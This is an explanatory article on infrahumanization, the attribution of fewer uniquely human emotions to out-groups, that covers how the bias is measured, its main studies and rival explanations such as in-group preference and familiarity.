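# Infrahumanization: the denial of uniquely human emotions to out-groups

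## What infrahumanization means and how it is measured

Infrahumanization is a proposed bias in how people judge out-groups, the groups they do not count as their own. According to the theory, people credit an out-group with fear, anger and pleasure about as readily as they credit their own group (the in-group), but less readily with nostalgia, hope or remorse, which they think only humans feel. *The emotional side of prejudice* (Leyens, Paladino and colleagues, 2000) set out the idea. Most of these researchers worked with Jacques-Philippe Leyens at the Catholic University of Louvain in Belgium or at the University of La Laguna in Tenerife, which is why many early studies compare Belgians with other Belgians, or Canary Islanders with mainland Spaniards.

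"Infra" is Latin for "below", and Leyens and his co-workers chose it to avoid the stronger word "dehumanization". Open dehumanization puts people outside the human species. The Nazis called Jews "rats", and Hutu-led Radio Rwanda used "cockroach" interchangeably with "Tutsi" (Vaes, Leyens and colleagues, 2012, *We are human, they are not*). People who talk like this know what they are saying and want others to hear it. Someone who infrahumanizes the people of a neighbouring region sees them as less human than their own group, but would agree, if asked, that they are all human beings. According to the theory, this happens outside awareness, in ordinary life, and does not require conflict between the groups.

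Demoulin, Rodriguez Torres and colleagues (2004), in *Emotional prejudice can lead to infra-humanisation*, propose that infrahumanization and dehumanization lie on a single continuum of humanity, with genocide and war at the far end. But crediting an out-group with slightly less hope does not by itself make a person more likely to call its members vermin. Critics of dehumanization as an explanation for atrocities point out that perpetrators often humiliated their victims in ways that depended on the victims being human. Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues (2023), in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, think infrahumanization answers this objection better, because perpetrators still see their victims as people, though lesser ones.

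### The argument from essences

The theory starts from psychological essentialism, the habit of treating things as if each had an underlying nature that makes it what it is and produces its visible features. People assume, for example, that something inside a lion makes it a lion and accounts for its mane and roar. They do not think this way about tables, because a table is defined by its use. The psychologists Rothbart and Taylor argued in 1992 that social groups are closer to tables, since people create them for human purposes, but that most people treat them like lions. Demoulin and colleagues go further and call this illogical, because a social construction cannot have an essence. Leyens and his co-workers based their argument on the fact that people think about groups this way, whether or not they are right to.

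1. People notice that groups differ, and they explain the differences by supposing that each group has its own essence.
2. People care most about their in-group and favour it over others.
3. They therefore take the essence of their in-group to be the superior one.
4. The superior essence is the human essence, the underlying nature that makes a group fully human, so people reserve it for the in-group.
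5. They therefore credit the out-group with less of whatever they regard as distinctively human, including certain emotions.

Steps 1 to 3 are reasonably coherent. The argument depends most on step 4, which has less support. A Parisian could think the French essence better than the Belgian one without thinking Belgians any less human. The support for step 4 comes mainly from anthropology. Claude Lévi-Strauss observed that many peoples call themselves by a name that means "humans", which implies that their neighbours are not fully human. This makes the step plausible, but it is evidence about what some societies call themselves, while the theory is about what students in Louvain or Tenerife unconsciously think of people in the next province.

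Step 2 is in-group preference, the general tendency to describe one's own group more favourably than another, which psychologists had documented long before 2000. It is a premise of the theory and also the most obvious rival explanation for any result the theory predicts. To show infrahumanization, an experimenter therefore has to find a result that in-group preference would not produce without steps 4 and 5.

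Demoulin and colleagues also expect the bias to be stronger in people who identify more with their in-group, because people who feel little attachment to their group have no particular reason to think its essence superior.

### What people regard as distinctively human

The concept of infrahumanization depends on what people regard as distinctively human. Leyens and his co-workers asked French-speaking students in Louvain-la-Neuve and Spanish students in Tenerife to list and rank the features that best define human nature, and judges then sorted the answers into categories. The two samples agreed closely. Intelligence came first, then *sentiment* (in Spanish, *sentimiento*), then language, with sociability and morality lower. *Differential Association of Uniquely and Non Uniquely Human Emotions with the Ingroup* (Paladino, Leyens and colleagues, 2002) reports that more than half of each sample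 gave priority to the same top three categories.

The researchers treat each of the three characteristics as necessary for full humanity and none as sufficient. They can therefore study just one, because denying a group any of the three would be enough to treat it as less than fully human. The lists do not quite establish that each characteristic is necessary, since a student who writes "language" under "human nature" has not said that a person without language is less human.

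Although intelligence topped the list, researchers chose to study emotions, partly because other psychologists had already shown that people discriminate on the basis of intelligence and language, whereas research on prejudice had paid little attention to emotions. Participants are also on their guard about intelligence. Norms of equality make it awkward to write that another group is stupid, but not to leave "nostalgia" unticked. Demoulin and colleagues put a third reason, status, first. Members of a poor or powerless group can hardly persuade themselves that they are cleverer than people with more schooling and better jobs, and in many studies they concede the point, but they can still believe that they feel more deeply. A South American immigrant told the researchers that his or her people were poor, unemployed and badly educated, and added: "I feel that we have something you do not have."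 If the theory is right, people at the bottom of a society should infrahumanize those at the top as well as the other way round. Researchers can test this with emotions but not with intelligence.

The students wrote *sentiment*, a French word with no English equivalent. French speakers use it for states that only people have, and *émotion* for states that dogs could have too. The students rarely wrote *émotion*, and when they did, they put it at the very end of the list. The distinction is old in Western philosophy. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues trace it to Aristotle, who treated some emotions as uniquely human in the *Rhetoric*, and find it again in David Hume's view that only humans have certain moral sentiments.

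Infrahumanization, as Leyens and his co-workers defined it, concerns only the comparison between humans and animals. The psychologist Nick Haslam later proposed that people also have another idea of humanity, based on warmth, emotionality and depth, and that people who deny these qualities to others see them as machines rather than animals.

### Which emotions count as uniquely human

To measure infrahumanization, researchers needed lists of emotion words, which they based on ordinary people's ratings. Demoulin, Leyens and colleagues (2004), in *Dimensions of "uniquely" and "non-uniquely" human emotions*, gave participants in Belgium, Spain and the United States emotion words in French, Dutch, Spanish and English, and asked them to rate how uniquely human each emotion was. Participants also rated other dimensions, including each emotion's intensity, duration and visibility to others, whether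 its cause lies inside or outside the person, the age at which it first appears, and how much it has to do with morality and thought.

The answers were much the same in all four languages. People judged the emotions they considered uniquely human to be less intense, less visible and less dependent on outside causes. They also thought these emotions appear later in life and have more to do with morality and thinking. Scientists who study emotion draw a similar line between "secondary" and "primary" emotions, so the researchers borrowed those terms. In this literature, secondary emotions are those people judge to be uniquely human, and primary emotions are those people think humans share with other animals. The most typical secondary emotions in English were tenderness, love, hope, guilt and shame. The most typical primary ones were surprise, rage, anger, pain, pleasure, happiness and fear.

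Participants placed the emotions on a continuum from primary to secondary, with no sharp boundary, and words near the middle can fall on either side depending on the language. For example, "happiness" is a primary emotion in the four-language list, where it corresponds to French *joie*. But Paladino and colleagues used *bonheur*, which they also translate as "happiness", as a secondary emotion. Researchers who use the English words without checking how local participants rate them may not be measuring what they intend to.

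In a statistical analysis, the ratings varied mainly along two dimensions: how human the emotion seemed, and its valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it is to the person who has it. Because these dimensions are distinct, researchers can assemble pleasant and unpleasant words for both primary and secondary emotions, which the measure requires. In a further study, the researchers timed responses instead of asking for opinions. Participants reacted faster to secondary emotions in a human context and to primary emotions in an animal context, so people make the distinction even when they aren't asked about it.

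These studies recorded what people believe about emotions and did not observe animals. Which emotions animals actually feel is a question for comparative research. Bard, Leavens and colleagues, in *Emotion cognition*, hold that only comparisons across species and across human cultures can show what is uniquely human in the way we deal with emotion. Infrahumanization research does not depend on the answer. If zoologists proved that dogs feel guilt, "guilt" would still serve as a secondary emotion in these studies as long as participants disbelieved the proof. But it is already a poor test word for a dog owner who is convinced that her dog feels guilt. Such beliefs may also vary by place. The four-language study covered western Europe and the United States, and Vaes and colleagues review research suggesting that cultures differ in their folk conception of what makes someone human.

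### The infrahumanization score

In the most common procedure, participants read a list that mixes primary emotions, secondary emotions and filler words, and pick the ten or twelve most typical of a group. Participants either do this for both the in-group and the out-group, or are split between the two. The paper *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* mentions two other formats, in which participants rate on a scale how characteristic each emotion is of a group or estimate how often its members feel it. Nobody mentions humanity in any of these procedures. Participants think they are describing Flemings or mainlanders, and the researcher infers from the pattern of their answers how human they consider each group.

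Demoulin and colleagues define the degree of infrahumanization as the extent to which people attribute more secondary emotions to the in-group than to the out-group, with primary emotions as the control. Write S for a participant's mean rating of the secondary emotions and P for the mean rating of the primary ones. The infrahumanization score is then

(S_in − S_out) − (P_in − P_out)

The first bracket is the gap between the groups on secondary emotions. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is the gap on primary emotions. When participants pick words instead of rating them, the share of words picked can replace the mean rating.

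Suppose northerners in some country rate both northerners and southerners on a scale from 1 to 7. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented case | S_in | S_out | P_in | P_out | Secondary gap | Primary gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: less hope and remorse for southerners | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B: less emotion of every kind for southerners | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
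| C: more rage and fear for southerners | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 |

Suppose northerners credit southerners with nearly as much fear and pleasure as themselves, but with clearly less hope and remorse. This is infrahumanization, because the gap is larger for secondary emotions (hope and remorse) than for primary emotions (fear and pleasure). Now suppose northerners simply think of southerners as cold, a common stereotype, and credit them with less of both kinds of emotion. If the gap on secondary emotions is equally large in both cases, a researcher who measured only those emotions would mistake a belief about reserve for a belief about humanity. Subtracting the primary gap from the secondary gap prevents this mistake, because the score is zero when southerners are seen as equally lacking in both.

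Case C shows a weakness of using a single number. The score is again 0.7, but northerners have credited southerners with more of the emotions that animals also have, and have denied them none. The theory predicts a different pattern, with a gap in the secondary emotions and little or none in the primary ones, though one might see the pattern in Case C as another way of portraying people as animal-like. It is therefore worth looking at the two gaps separately when a study reports them.

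The subtraction cancels a general shortfall only if the shortfall is the same number of points for both kinds of emotion. Suppose northerners rate their own group 5.0 on secondary emotions and 4.0 on primary ones, and rate southerners a fifth lower on both. The gaps are then 1.0 and 0.8, so the score is 0.2, even though northerners haven't singled out the secondary emotions. For this reason, I would not make much of a very small score unless the in-group's ratings on the two kinds of emotion were similar.

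Even a clear case A can be interpreted in other ways, because the two lists differ in more than humanity. People also link secondary emotions to morality, maturity and thought, so northerners who believe southerners are childish might attribute less remorse to them for that reason alone. Participants may also be thinking of a group's circumstances rather than its nature. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues give the example of a disadvantaged group, to which people might ascribe shame and resentment because of how others treat it. That would raise the out-group's ratings on secondary emotions and could hide a real bias.

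### Why the unpleasant emotions matter

The rival explanation from step 2 of the argument, that people merely prefer their in-group, has not been ruled out. If it is right, people should attribute pleasant emotions to their in-group and unpleasant ones to others, whether or not animals share those emotions. Infrahumanization theory instead predicts that people will attribute uniquely human emotions more to their in-group, even when those emotions are unpleasant.

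| Kind of emotion | Examples | If people infrahumanize | If people merely prefer their in-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant secondary | hope, tenderness | more for the in-group | more for the in-group |
| Unpleasant secondary | guilt, shame | more for the in-group | more for the out-group |
| Pleasant primary | pleasure, happiness | no difference | more for the in-group |
| Unpleasant primary | fear, rage | no difference | more for the out-group |

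The two accounts make the same prediction only for pleasant secondary emotions, so finding that people attribute more hope and tenderness to their own group does little to distinguish between them. Comparing these words with pleasant primary ones helps, provided that the two sets are equally pleasant, which is hard to arrange. In the first experiment by Paladino and colleagues, the secondary words scored 6.4 out of 7 for pleasantness in a pre-test and the primary words 5.8. With this list, a participant who assigned emotions to their own group purely by pleasantness would have produced a positive infrahumanization score. The researchers noticed the problem and chose more closely balanced words for their later experiments.

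Guilt and shame provide a better test of the theory than pleasant emotions do. Because they are unpleasant, a person who only wanted to flatter the in-group would have no motive to attribute them to it. The theory predicts that people will do so anyway, since an emotion is part of the human essence if animals lack it. The students in Louvain-la-Neuve and Tenerife had written *sentiments* on their lists, without specifying pleasant ones. Terskova and Agadullina (2022), in *The Role of Valence and Uniqueness of Emotions*, treat this as the main difference between infrahumanization and in-group preference. Valence does not make an emotion more or less human, so the gap between groups has to appear for both pleasant and unpleasant secondary emotions. If it appeared only for the pleasant ones, in-group preference would be enough to explain it.

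In 2001, Leyens and his co-workers first gave their word lists to Canary Islanders and mainland Spaniards. Each group attributed more secondary emotions to itself than to the other, including unpleasant ones, but attributed primary emotions about equally to both. The test may be flawed, however, if secondary emotions are also more flattering. Remorse, for example, is painful to feel but reflects well on the person who feels it. In *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025) ask how far this problem extends to the secondary emotions usually used.

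## Questionnaire studies of nations, regions and other real groups

### Canary Islanders and mainland Spaniards

In 2001, Leyens and his co-workers published the first questionnaire experiments, which compared students from the Canary Islands with students from mainland Spain. Mainlanders have higher status than islanders. According to Demoulin and colleagues, islanders are reputed to be sociable but incompetent, and mainlanders competent but unsociable.

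In the first experiment, students read a list of pleasant emotions, some primary and some secondary, and picked the ones that described either their own group or the other. Both islanders and mainlanders picked more secondary emotions for the in-group than for the out-group. They also picked more primary emotions for the out-group, according to Rohmann, Niedenthal and colleagues (2009), in *The Attribution of Primary and Secondary Emotions to the In-Group*. In-group preference can explain the first result, since every word on the list was pleasant, but it does not easily explain the second. Students who only wanted to flatter the in-group would have given it more of the primary emotions too, unless they found the secondary words more flattering and picked those instead.

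The second experiment added unpleasant emotions. Students first answered questions about how strongly they identified with their region. They then saw 26 words: pleasant and unpleasant primary and secondary emotions, the words "talent" and "intelligence", and filler traits related to competence and warmth. Half the students picked about twelve words typical of the in-group, and the other half did the same for the out-group. Students gave the in-group more secondary emotions, both pleasant and unpleasant, but gave primary emotions about equally to both groups. The status of the students' own group made no significant difference to these results.

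Status did affect ratings of intelligence. The mainlanders rated themselves as much more intelligent than the islanders. The islanders described the mainlanders as hard-working and calculating, but rated the two groups as equally intelligent. So the higher-status group claimed an advantage on both intelligence and emotions, two of the characteristics that people regard as distinctively human, while the lower-status group claimed one only on emotions.

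Mainlanders and islanders each attributed fewer secondary emotions to the other group than to their own. Condescension could explain the mainlanders' answers, because people who think islanders incompetent might doubt that islanders feel much that requires reflection. It would not explain the islanders' answers, since they had no such stereotype of mainlanders. Islanders did think mainlanders cold, which might have made them less likely to attribute emotions such as "tenderness" to mainlanders. A sceptic could therefore explain each group's answers by a different stereotype, but would have to accept that two unrelated stereotypes happened to produce the same pattern.

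Having the two groups judge each other also protects against stereotypes they share. If everyone in Spain thought islanders were more emotional, islanders would pick more emotions for the in-group and mainlanders would pick more for the out-group. The two tendencies would cancel when researchers averaged across the groups.

Leyens and his co-workers also wanted to show that infrahumanization does not require conflict. The two Spanish groups are a weaker test of this because, although there was no open hostility between them, Demoulin and colleagues describe a history of mild conflict and say that islanders resent the presence of mainlanders on the islands. Studies of French-speaking Belgians judging the French, and of East Coast Americans judging Mexicans, provide better evidence. Participants did a reasoning task in which they chose the pairing of a group and an emotion that they thought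 most important for testing a rule. Across four such studies, two of them with groups in mild conflict, 29% chose the in-group paired with a secondary emotion and 19% chose the out-group paired with one. The difference was significant in both studies that the researchers classed as free of conflict, though that label is easier to accept for Belgians and the French than for Americans and Mexicans.

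In the third experiment of 2001, the researchers tried to find out whether a gap between two groups arises because people add something to the in-group or because they take something away from the out-group. Canary Islanders kept running averages of two series of numbers, one for islanders and one for mainlanders. Some participants learned that the numbers stood for levels of secondary emotions (*sentimiento*), others for primary emotions (*emoción*), and others for calcium, which the researchers expected to be neutral. The researchers arranged the numbers so that participants would make few errors in the first half and more in the second.

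The final averages for the two groups differed only when the numbers stood for secondary emotions. The islanders' average was about the same as in the other two conditions, but the mainlanders' was lower, so participants had underestimated the out-group rather than inflated the in-group. Nobody was picking individual words, so the pleasantness of a particular word can't have produced this result. But only the lower-status group, the islanders, took part, and *sentimiento* may itself sound like a good thing to have a lot of.

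### Familiarity as a rival explanation

People think secondary emotions are less visible than primary ones. They can see fear on a stranger's face, for example, but may learn of nostalgia only in conversation with a friend. Most people spend more time with their own group, so they may attribute more secondary emotions to it because they have seen more of them there. If so, the results are not evidence that people see out-groups as less human.

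Cortes, Demoulin and colleagues (2005), in *Infrahumanization or familiarity?*, tested whether familiarity explains the effect by asking people to rate themselves. People know their own hidden feelings best, so if familiarity were the explanation, they should attribute the most secondary emotions to themselves, fewer to the in-group and the fewest to the out-group.

In the first study, Canary Islanders did the same word-picking task as in 2001 for one of three targets: themselves, islanders or mainlanders. They picked the most secondary emotions for islanders, fewer for themselves and fewest for mainlanders. The number of primary emotions did not differ between targets. Familiarity would predict more secondary emotions for the self than for the in-group.

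Demoulin and colleagues discuss a weakness in this comparison. Someone who describes only herself probably thinks of her personal quirks and not of herself as an islander. In the second study, participants therefore described themselves together with either islanders or mainlanders. They now picked as many secondary emotions for themselves as for the in-group, and many more for themselves than for the out-group. Their choices of primary emotions again showed no such difference.

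The two studies count against the simplest version of the familiarity account, in which people always attribute more secondary emotions to those they know better. They don't exclude a version in which the effect of knowledge levels off. Ordinary contact with one's own group may be enough to learn that its members feel hope and remorse. People's extra knowledge of themselves would then add nothing, and they would attribute secondary emotions equally to themselves and the in-group, as they did in the second study.

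The third study comes closer to testing the ceiling version, because it compared out-groups that participants knew to different degrees. According to Vaes and colleagues, participants reported how many members of each out-group they knew and how much contact they had with them. Neither predicted how much they infrahumanized the group. Vaes and colleagues regard the familiarity explanation as refuted. Demoulin and colleagues, who include most of the researchers who ran the studies, are more cautious and call for experiments that manipulate familiarity instead of measuring it. Their caution seems right, because people usually know neighbouring groups best but also quarrel with them most, so the effects of contact and friction could mask each other.

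Other evidence suggests that familiarity has some influence. Mosso and Russo (2019), in *The Perception of Instability and Legitimacy of Status Differences*, summarise a 2011 study by Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues of out-groups from around the world. The study found that infrahumanization was related to similarity to the in-group, friendship between the groups and knowledge of the out-group, but not to status. Knowledge of a group is close to contact with its members, though not quite the same. Familiarity is unlikely to account for the whole effect, given how participants in Cortes's studies described themselves.

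### The French and the Germans

Leyens and his co-workers wrote in 2000 that people infrahumanize an out-group only if they see it as "radically different" and attribute another essence to it. Rohmann and colleagues looked for the limits of the effect by studying two nations with similar standing and friendly relations.

Their first study took place in parks, cafés and train stations, where they recruited 169 adults, 90 in France and 79 in Germany. Participants picked 10 to 12 words from a list of 26 to describe either a typical French person or a typical German. The twelve emotions on the list were:

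| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | joy, pleasure, surprise | fright, pain, sadness |
| Secondary | happiness, admiration, hope | indignation, melancholy, contempt |

In pre-tests with other people, the primary and secondary words were almost equally desirable to feel (3.99 and 4.03 on a scale from 0 to 7). Participants in the main study rated the conflict between the two countries at 2.66 out of 7. They rated the equality of their status at 4.28, barely above the midpoint of 4, so "equal status" describes what the researchers intended somewhat better than what participants thought.

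The second study used the same list with 423 psychology students in Münster, Clermont-Ferrand and Paris. The next table gives the mean number of words picked, out of a possible 3. Applying the formula in the previous section to these means gives scores of 0.34 for the first study and 0.50 for the second.

| | In-group | Out-group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, secondary emotions | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 (not significant) |
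| Study 1, primary emotions | 0.79 | 1.03 | −0.24 |
| Study 2, secondary emotions | 1.20 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Study 2, primary emotions | 0.74 | 1.03 | −0.29 |

The French and Germans in the first study barely denied each other uniquely human emotions. Most of the score of 0.34 comes from the primary emotions, which each nation attributed more to the other than to itself. A researcher who looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that the two nations infrahumanized each other. This is a real instance of case C in the invented example of northerners and southerners.

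Rohmann and colleagues suggest that equals find it hard to deny each other's humanity, and express their sense of difference more subtly by attributing extra animal emotions to the other side. They give rage as an example, but the primary emotions on their list were milder and did not include it. The pattern also did not depend on valence, so the French and Germans attributed more joy to each other as well as more pain. This is hard to explain as mere preference for one's own nation, and hard to read as an insult. A more mundane explanation is that participants could pick only a dozen words, and used more of their picks on other words when they described their own country.

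In the second study, the usual gap in secondary emotions appeared alongside the gap in primary ones. As an extra task beforehand, half the students listed reasons for preferring to live in their own country rather than the other one, and the rest listed reasons for preferring Europe to North America. Rohmann and colleagues expected infrahumanization only in the first half, because thinking of themselves as Europeans should lead the French and Germans to see each other as members of one larger group, but both halves infrahumanized equally.

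They conclude that any comparison favoring one's own group may be enough to cause infrahumanization between equals. The evidence for this is thin. Every student in the second study made some comparison, so the only people who made none were in the first study. Those people were older, fewer and mostly approached in public places rather than in psychology classes. The two gaps in secondary emotions, 0.10 and 0.21, differ by only about one standard error on the published figures, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The second study may have detected a small effect that the first was too small to detect.

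The writing task also failed to shift students' identification as intended. Students who wrote about their country identified with it no more than those who wrote about Europe, and those who wrote about Europe identified with Europe only slightly more than the others did (5.10 against 4.92 out of 7). So we cannot tell from this study whether thinking of oneself as European reduces infrahumanization.

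### Identification with the in-group

Several questionnaire studies support the prediction that people who identify more with their in-group infrahumanize more. Demoulin and colleagues report unpublished data from British students, who described Britain and Germany by choosing from a list of twelve words. Only those who identified strongly with Britain infrahumanized the Germans. But the emotions on the list were all pleasant, and people who identify with their country presumably also like it more, so the result could reflect in-group preference rather than infrahumanization.

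Among Italian students who described Italians and Germans, those who identified more with Italy attributed more secondary emotions to Italians. Identification made no difference to the number of secondary emotions they attributed to Germans, though strong identifiers tended to give Germans more primary emotions. Attachment to the in-group therefore seems to raise people's view of their own group's humanity more than it lowers their view of the out-group's. This does not fit well with the number-averaging experiment, in which islanders underestimated the out-group but did not overestimate the in-group. The Italian students also answered the identification questions after describing both nations, so describing their compatriots generously might well have made them identify more with Italy.

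Rohmann and colleagues found only weak support for their conclusion that identification seems to be necessary for infrahumanization. In their first study, people who identified strongly with their nation attributed more secondary emotions to it than to the other nation (1.10 against 0.85), while weaker identifiers made little distinction (1.19 against 1.10). The gap among strong identifiers fell just short of significance, as did the test of whether national identification mattered. In the second study, which had more than twice as many people, identification made no difference. However, few participants in either study were indifferent to their country, so neither was a good test of whether people without such an attachment infrahumanize.

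The evidence on identifying with a larger group that includes both sides is also mixed. Identifying as European had no effect on infrahumanization among the French and Germans. *Superordinate categorization as a moderator of mutual infrahumanization* (2009) reports two studies of groups in an interracial conflict, where a shared identity did seem to matter. In the first, people infrahumanized the out-group less if they believed that its members identified with the larger group. In the second, they did so less if they themselves identified with the larger group, and those only weakly attached to their own group did not infrahumanize at all. Perhaps a shared identity matters more when the two sides are in conflict, and there was little conflict between the French and Germans. Neither of the 2009 studies assigned identities at random, however, and people who dislike the out-group may be reluctant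 to identify with a larger group that includes it.

### Status

Leyens and his co-workers concluded from the founding experiments that status is irrelevant to infrahumanization, and the 2011 study of out-groups around the world supported this. Later work has made the conclusion harder to defend. Vaes and colleagues, including Leyens, list both status and power among the factors that affect how far people deny humanity to an out-group.

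Vaes and Paladino asked northern Italians about nine out-groups, using personality traits instead of emotions. Each participant rated how typical each trait was of northern Italians and of one out-group, and how uniquely human and how desirable the trait was. The researchers then tested whether how uniquely human a trait was predicted how typical it was after controlling for desirability, which directly addresses in-group preference.

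Participants judged the traits typical of northern Italians to be uniquely human in eight of the nine comparisons. They judged the typical traits of Roma, Albanians, Moroccans, Japanese and Cubans to be more animal-like, but not those of southern Italians, Brazilians, Americans or Germans. Roma, Albanians and Moroccans, whom Italians stereotype as both cold and incompetent, fared worst. But low status cannot fully explain even these results, because the Japanese, whom Italians regard as highly competent, also fared badly, while southern Italians, whom they regard as incompetent, did not.

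The studies may disagree partly because some measured traits and others measured emotions. Traits such as rationality are close to competence, whereas researchers chose emotions because they expected them to depend less on status. Finding that status affects the attribution of human traits therefore does not contradict finding that it has no effect on the attribution of secondary emotions.

Mosso and Russo suggest that a group's status matters less than what its members think about that status. They asked 429 Italian psychology students whether the difference in status between Italians and African immigrants was legitimate, and whether it was likely to change. The students then read four short stories about something good or bad happening to an Italian or to an African immigrant. In one, a painter expected praise from a jury and got a very bad verdict. The students ticked which of eight listed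 emotions the character might have felt.

The students attributed pleasant emotions equally to Italians and immigrants. They attributed far more unpleasant secondary emotions (disappointment and shame) to Italians than to immigrants (1.27 versus 0.26), but only slightly more unpleasant primary emotions (sadness and anger, 1.15 versus 1.00). In-group preference can't explain this, because it would have led students to attribute less disappointment and shame to Italians. But infrahumanization should also have appeared in the pleasant emotions, and it did not. The size of the gap in secondary emotions is also suspicious. Each student read different stories about the Italians and the immigrants, so unless the names were rotated evenly between stories, differences in plot may explain some of the gap.

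Students infrahumanized more if they thought the difference in status could change, but only if they also thought the difference was legitimate. Mosso and Russo take this to mean that people defend a privilege when they believe they deserve it and fear losing it. The combined effect was barely statistically significant, and the full model, including gender, age and politics, explained about 7% of the variation between students. Mosso and Russo measured each belief with a single question. All the students belonged to the higher-status group, so the study doesn't show whether lower-status people react to instability in the same way.

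### Which out-groups are relevant

In-group identification cannot explain why the same northern Italians treated some out-groups differently from others. Infrahumanization also seems to depend on whether people find a comparison with the out-group meaningful. Rohmann and colleagues cite work by Leyens and his co-workers in which male and female students from different academic departments attributed more secondary emotions to their own sex, but classmates did not. The difference between men and women was the same in both cases, and Rohmann and colleagues suggest that the result changed because classmates had a group in common.

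Germans were the exception among the nine out-groups in the Italian study. When northern Italians compared themselves with Germans, they did not even judge their own typical traits to be especially human. Vaes and colleagues suspect that the comparison made participants think of Europe, which contains both nations. This is possible, but it is a guess made after the fact, and participants in a French–German comparison still showed infrahumanization after writing about Europe.

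The effect also depends on seeing the other person as a member of a group. *Emotional prejudice, essentialism, and nationalism* (2003), a lecture on the research of Leyens's team, reports that infrahumanization disappears when people learn an out-group member's full name or take that person's perspective. If so, a questionnaire about "the typical German" may overstate how much people would infrahumanize a German colleague.

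### The limits of comparing existing groups

Most of these questionnaires ask which words are typical of a group, not what its members are capable of feeling. A mainlander who leaves "melancholy" unticked for islanders may believe that they are as capable of melancholy as anyone but feel it less because they live in a sunny place. The theory requires the stronger interpretation, that the mainlander sees islanders as less human, but either belief could produce the same answers.

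Existing groups also differ in ways that researchers cannot remove by choosing better words for the questionnaire. The French and Germans have different languages, manners and memories of the same wars, so some of what participants say about each other may be accurate. When both groups judge each other, a real difference that both perceive cancels out, but in many studies researchers asked only one group. Italians who think that African immigrants have been through much worse than having a painting judged badly might expect them to feel less disappointment, without thinking them any less human. Researchers would still count this answer as infrahumanization.

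Studying both sides still leaves some differences between in-group and out-group. French and German people alike know more about their own history, feel loyal to it and have learned from childhood to describe it in a certain way. These questionnaires also do not show whether secondary emotions sound kinder than primary ones, because the researchers matched the words for how pleasant the emotions are to feel, not for how kind they sound. To find out whether group membership alone is enough to cause infrahumanization, researchers have to create groups that have no past.

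## Whether the emotion words measured humanness or kindness

### Unpleasant emotions that reflect well on people

Harriet Over, a psychologist at the University of York, has argued that research on dehumanization leaves out unattractive human qualities, such as jealousy, arrogance and bitterness. People who dislike an out-group may think it less rational and refined than their own group, but they may also think it more jealous and arrogant. A researcher who asks only about rationality and refinement would then conclude that these people see the out-group as less human, when they merely think badly of it.

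Infrahumanization researchers seemed able to rule out simple in-group preference, because their lists of uniquely human emotions included unpleasant ones such as guilt, shame and remorse. But in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, Enock, Tipper and Over (2021) point out that people think better of a wrongdoer who feels remorse than of one who doesn't. They therefore distinguish an emotion's valence, or how pleasant it is to feel, from its prosociality, or how kind people think someone is who often feels it. Schadenfreude, or pleasure at another person's misfortune, is pleasant to feel but unkind.

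A list can be balanced for valence and still contain kinder secondary emotions than primary ones. In the second experiment of 2001, on Canary Islanders and mainlanders, the unpleasant primary emotions were aversion, anger and irritation, and the unpleasant secondary ones were melancholia, resignation and disarray (in Bunce and colleagues' English versions). All six are unpleasant to feel, but an angry, irritable person is harder on other people than a melancholy, resigned one. Islanders who simply thought islanders were nicer might have given the anger to mainlanders and kept the melancholia, along with the pleasant words of both kinds, for themselves. The two groups would then get roughly the same number of primary emotions, with more joy for islanders and more anger for mainlanders, but islanders would get most of the secondary emotions. Leyens and his co-workers took the same overall pattern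 as evidence of infrahumanization.

Guilt and shame therefore rule out in-group preference only if people flatter groups with pleasant emotions rather than kind ones.

| Kind of emotion | Examples | If people infrahumanize | If people credit their in-group with pleasant emotions | If people credit their in-group with kind emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant but kind secondary | remorse, guilt | more for the in-group | more for the out-group | more for the in-group |
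| Unpleasant and unkind secondary | contempt, scorn | more for the in-group | more for the out-group | more for the out-group |
| Kind primary | tenderness, happiness | no difference | more for the in-group | more for the in-group |
| Unkind primary | anger, hostility | no difference | more for the out-group | more for the out-group |

Terskova and Agadullina's criterion, that the gap should appear for both pleasant and unpleasant secondary emotions, is therefore not strict enough, because the gap also has to appear for unkind ones. Mosso and Russo found that Italian students attributed more disappointment and shame to Italians than to African immigrants, but the same doubt applies because neither emotion is obviously unkind.

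The primary emotions offer a second way to tell the accounts apart, and the early results favour the theory. If students were sorting words by kindness, they should have given more joy to their own group and more anger to the other. Enock and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies did not find that differences between groups depended on whether the emotions were positive or negative. But picking a dozen words from a list is a coarse measure that could easily miss a modest tendency of this sort.

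### Adding arrogance and contempt

Enock and colleagues first had 60 people rate 54 emotion words for valence, prosociality and how uniquely human they are. The raters judged guilt, remorse, resignation and melancholy to be unpleasant but not antisocial. The team ran two sets of six online experiments, each with 130 new participants, who rated from 0 to 100 how strongly typical members of the in-group and the out-group feel each of 16 emotions. The first set used the usual emotion words, and the second replaced the merely unpleasant emotions with antisocial ones.

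| | First six experiments | Second six experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary, pleasant or kind | nostalgia, optimism, humility, hope | nostalgia, optimism, humility, hope |
| Secondary, unpleasant or unkind | disillusion, regret, melancholy, remorse | arrogance, schadenfreude, contempt, scorn |
| Primary, pleasant or kind | happiness, tenderness, surprise, love | happiness, tenderness, love, friendliness |
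| Primary, unpleasant or unkind | fear, loneliness, sadness, nervousness | hostility, irritation, anger, disgust |

Both sets used the same six out-groups: Muslims (judged by Christians), criminals, child molesters, opponents of vaccination, climate change deniers, and people who ignored Covid-19 social distancing rules. The researchers collected the data in early April 2020, just over a week into the British lockdown.

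With the usual words, the results partly fit the theory. Participants credited four of the out-groups with less of the secondary emotions, both pleasant and unpleasant, but also with less of some primary emotions. The exceptions were criminals and opponents of vaccination, to whom participants attributed fewer pleasant emotions and more unpleasant ones, as would be expected from simple preference.

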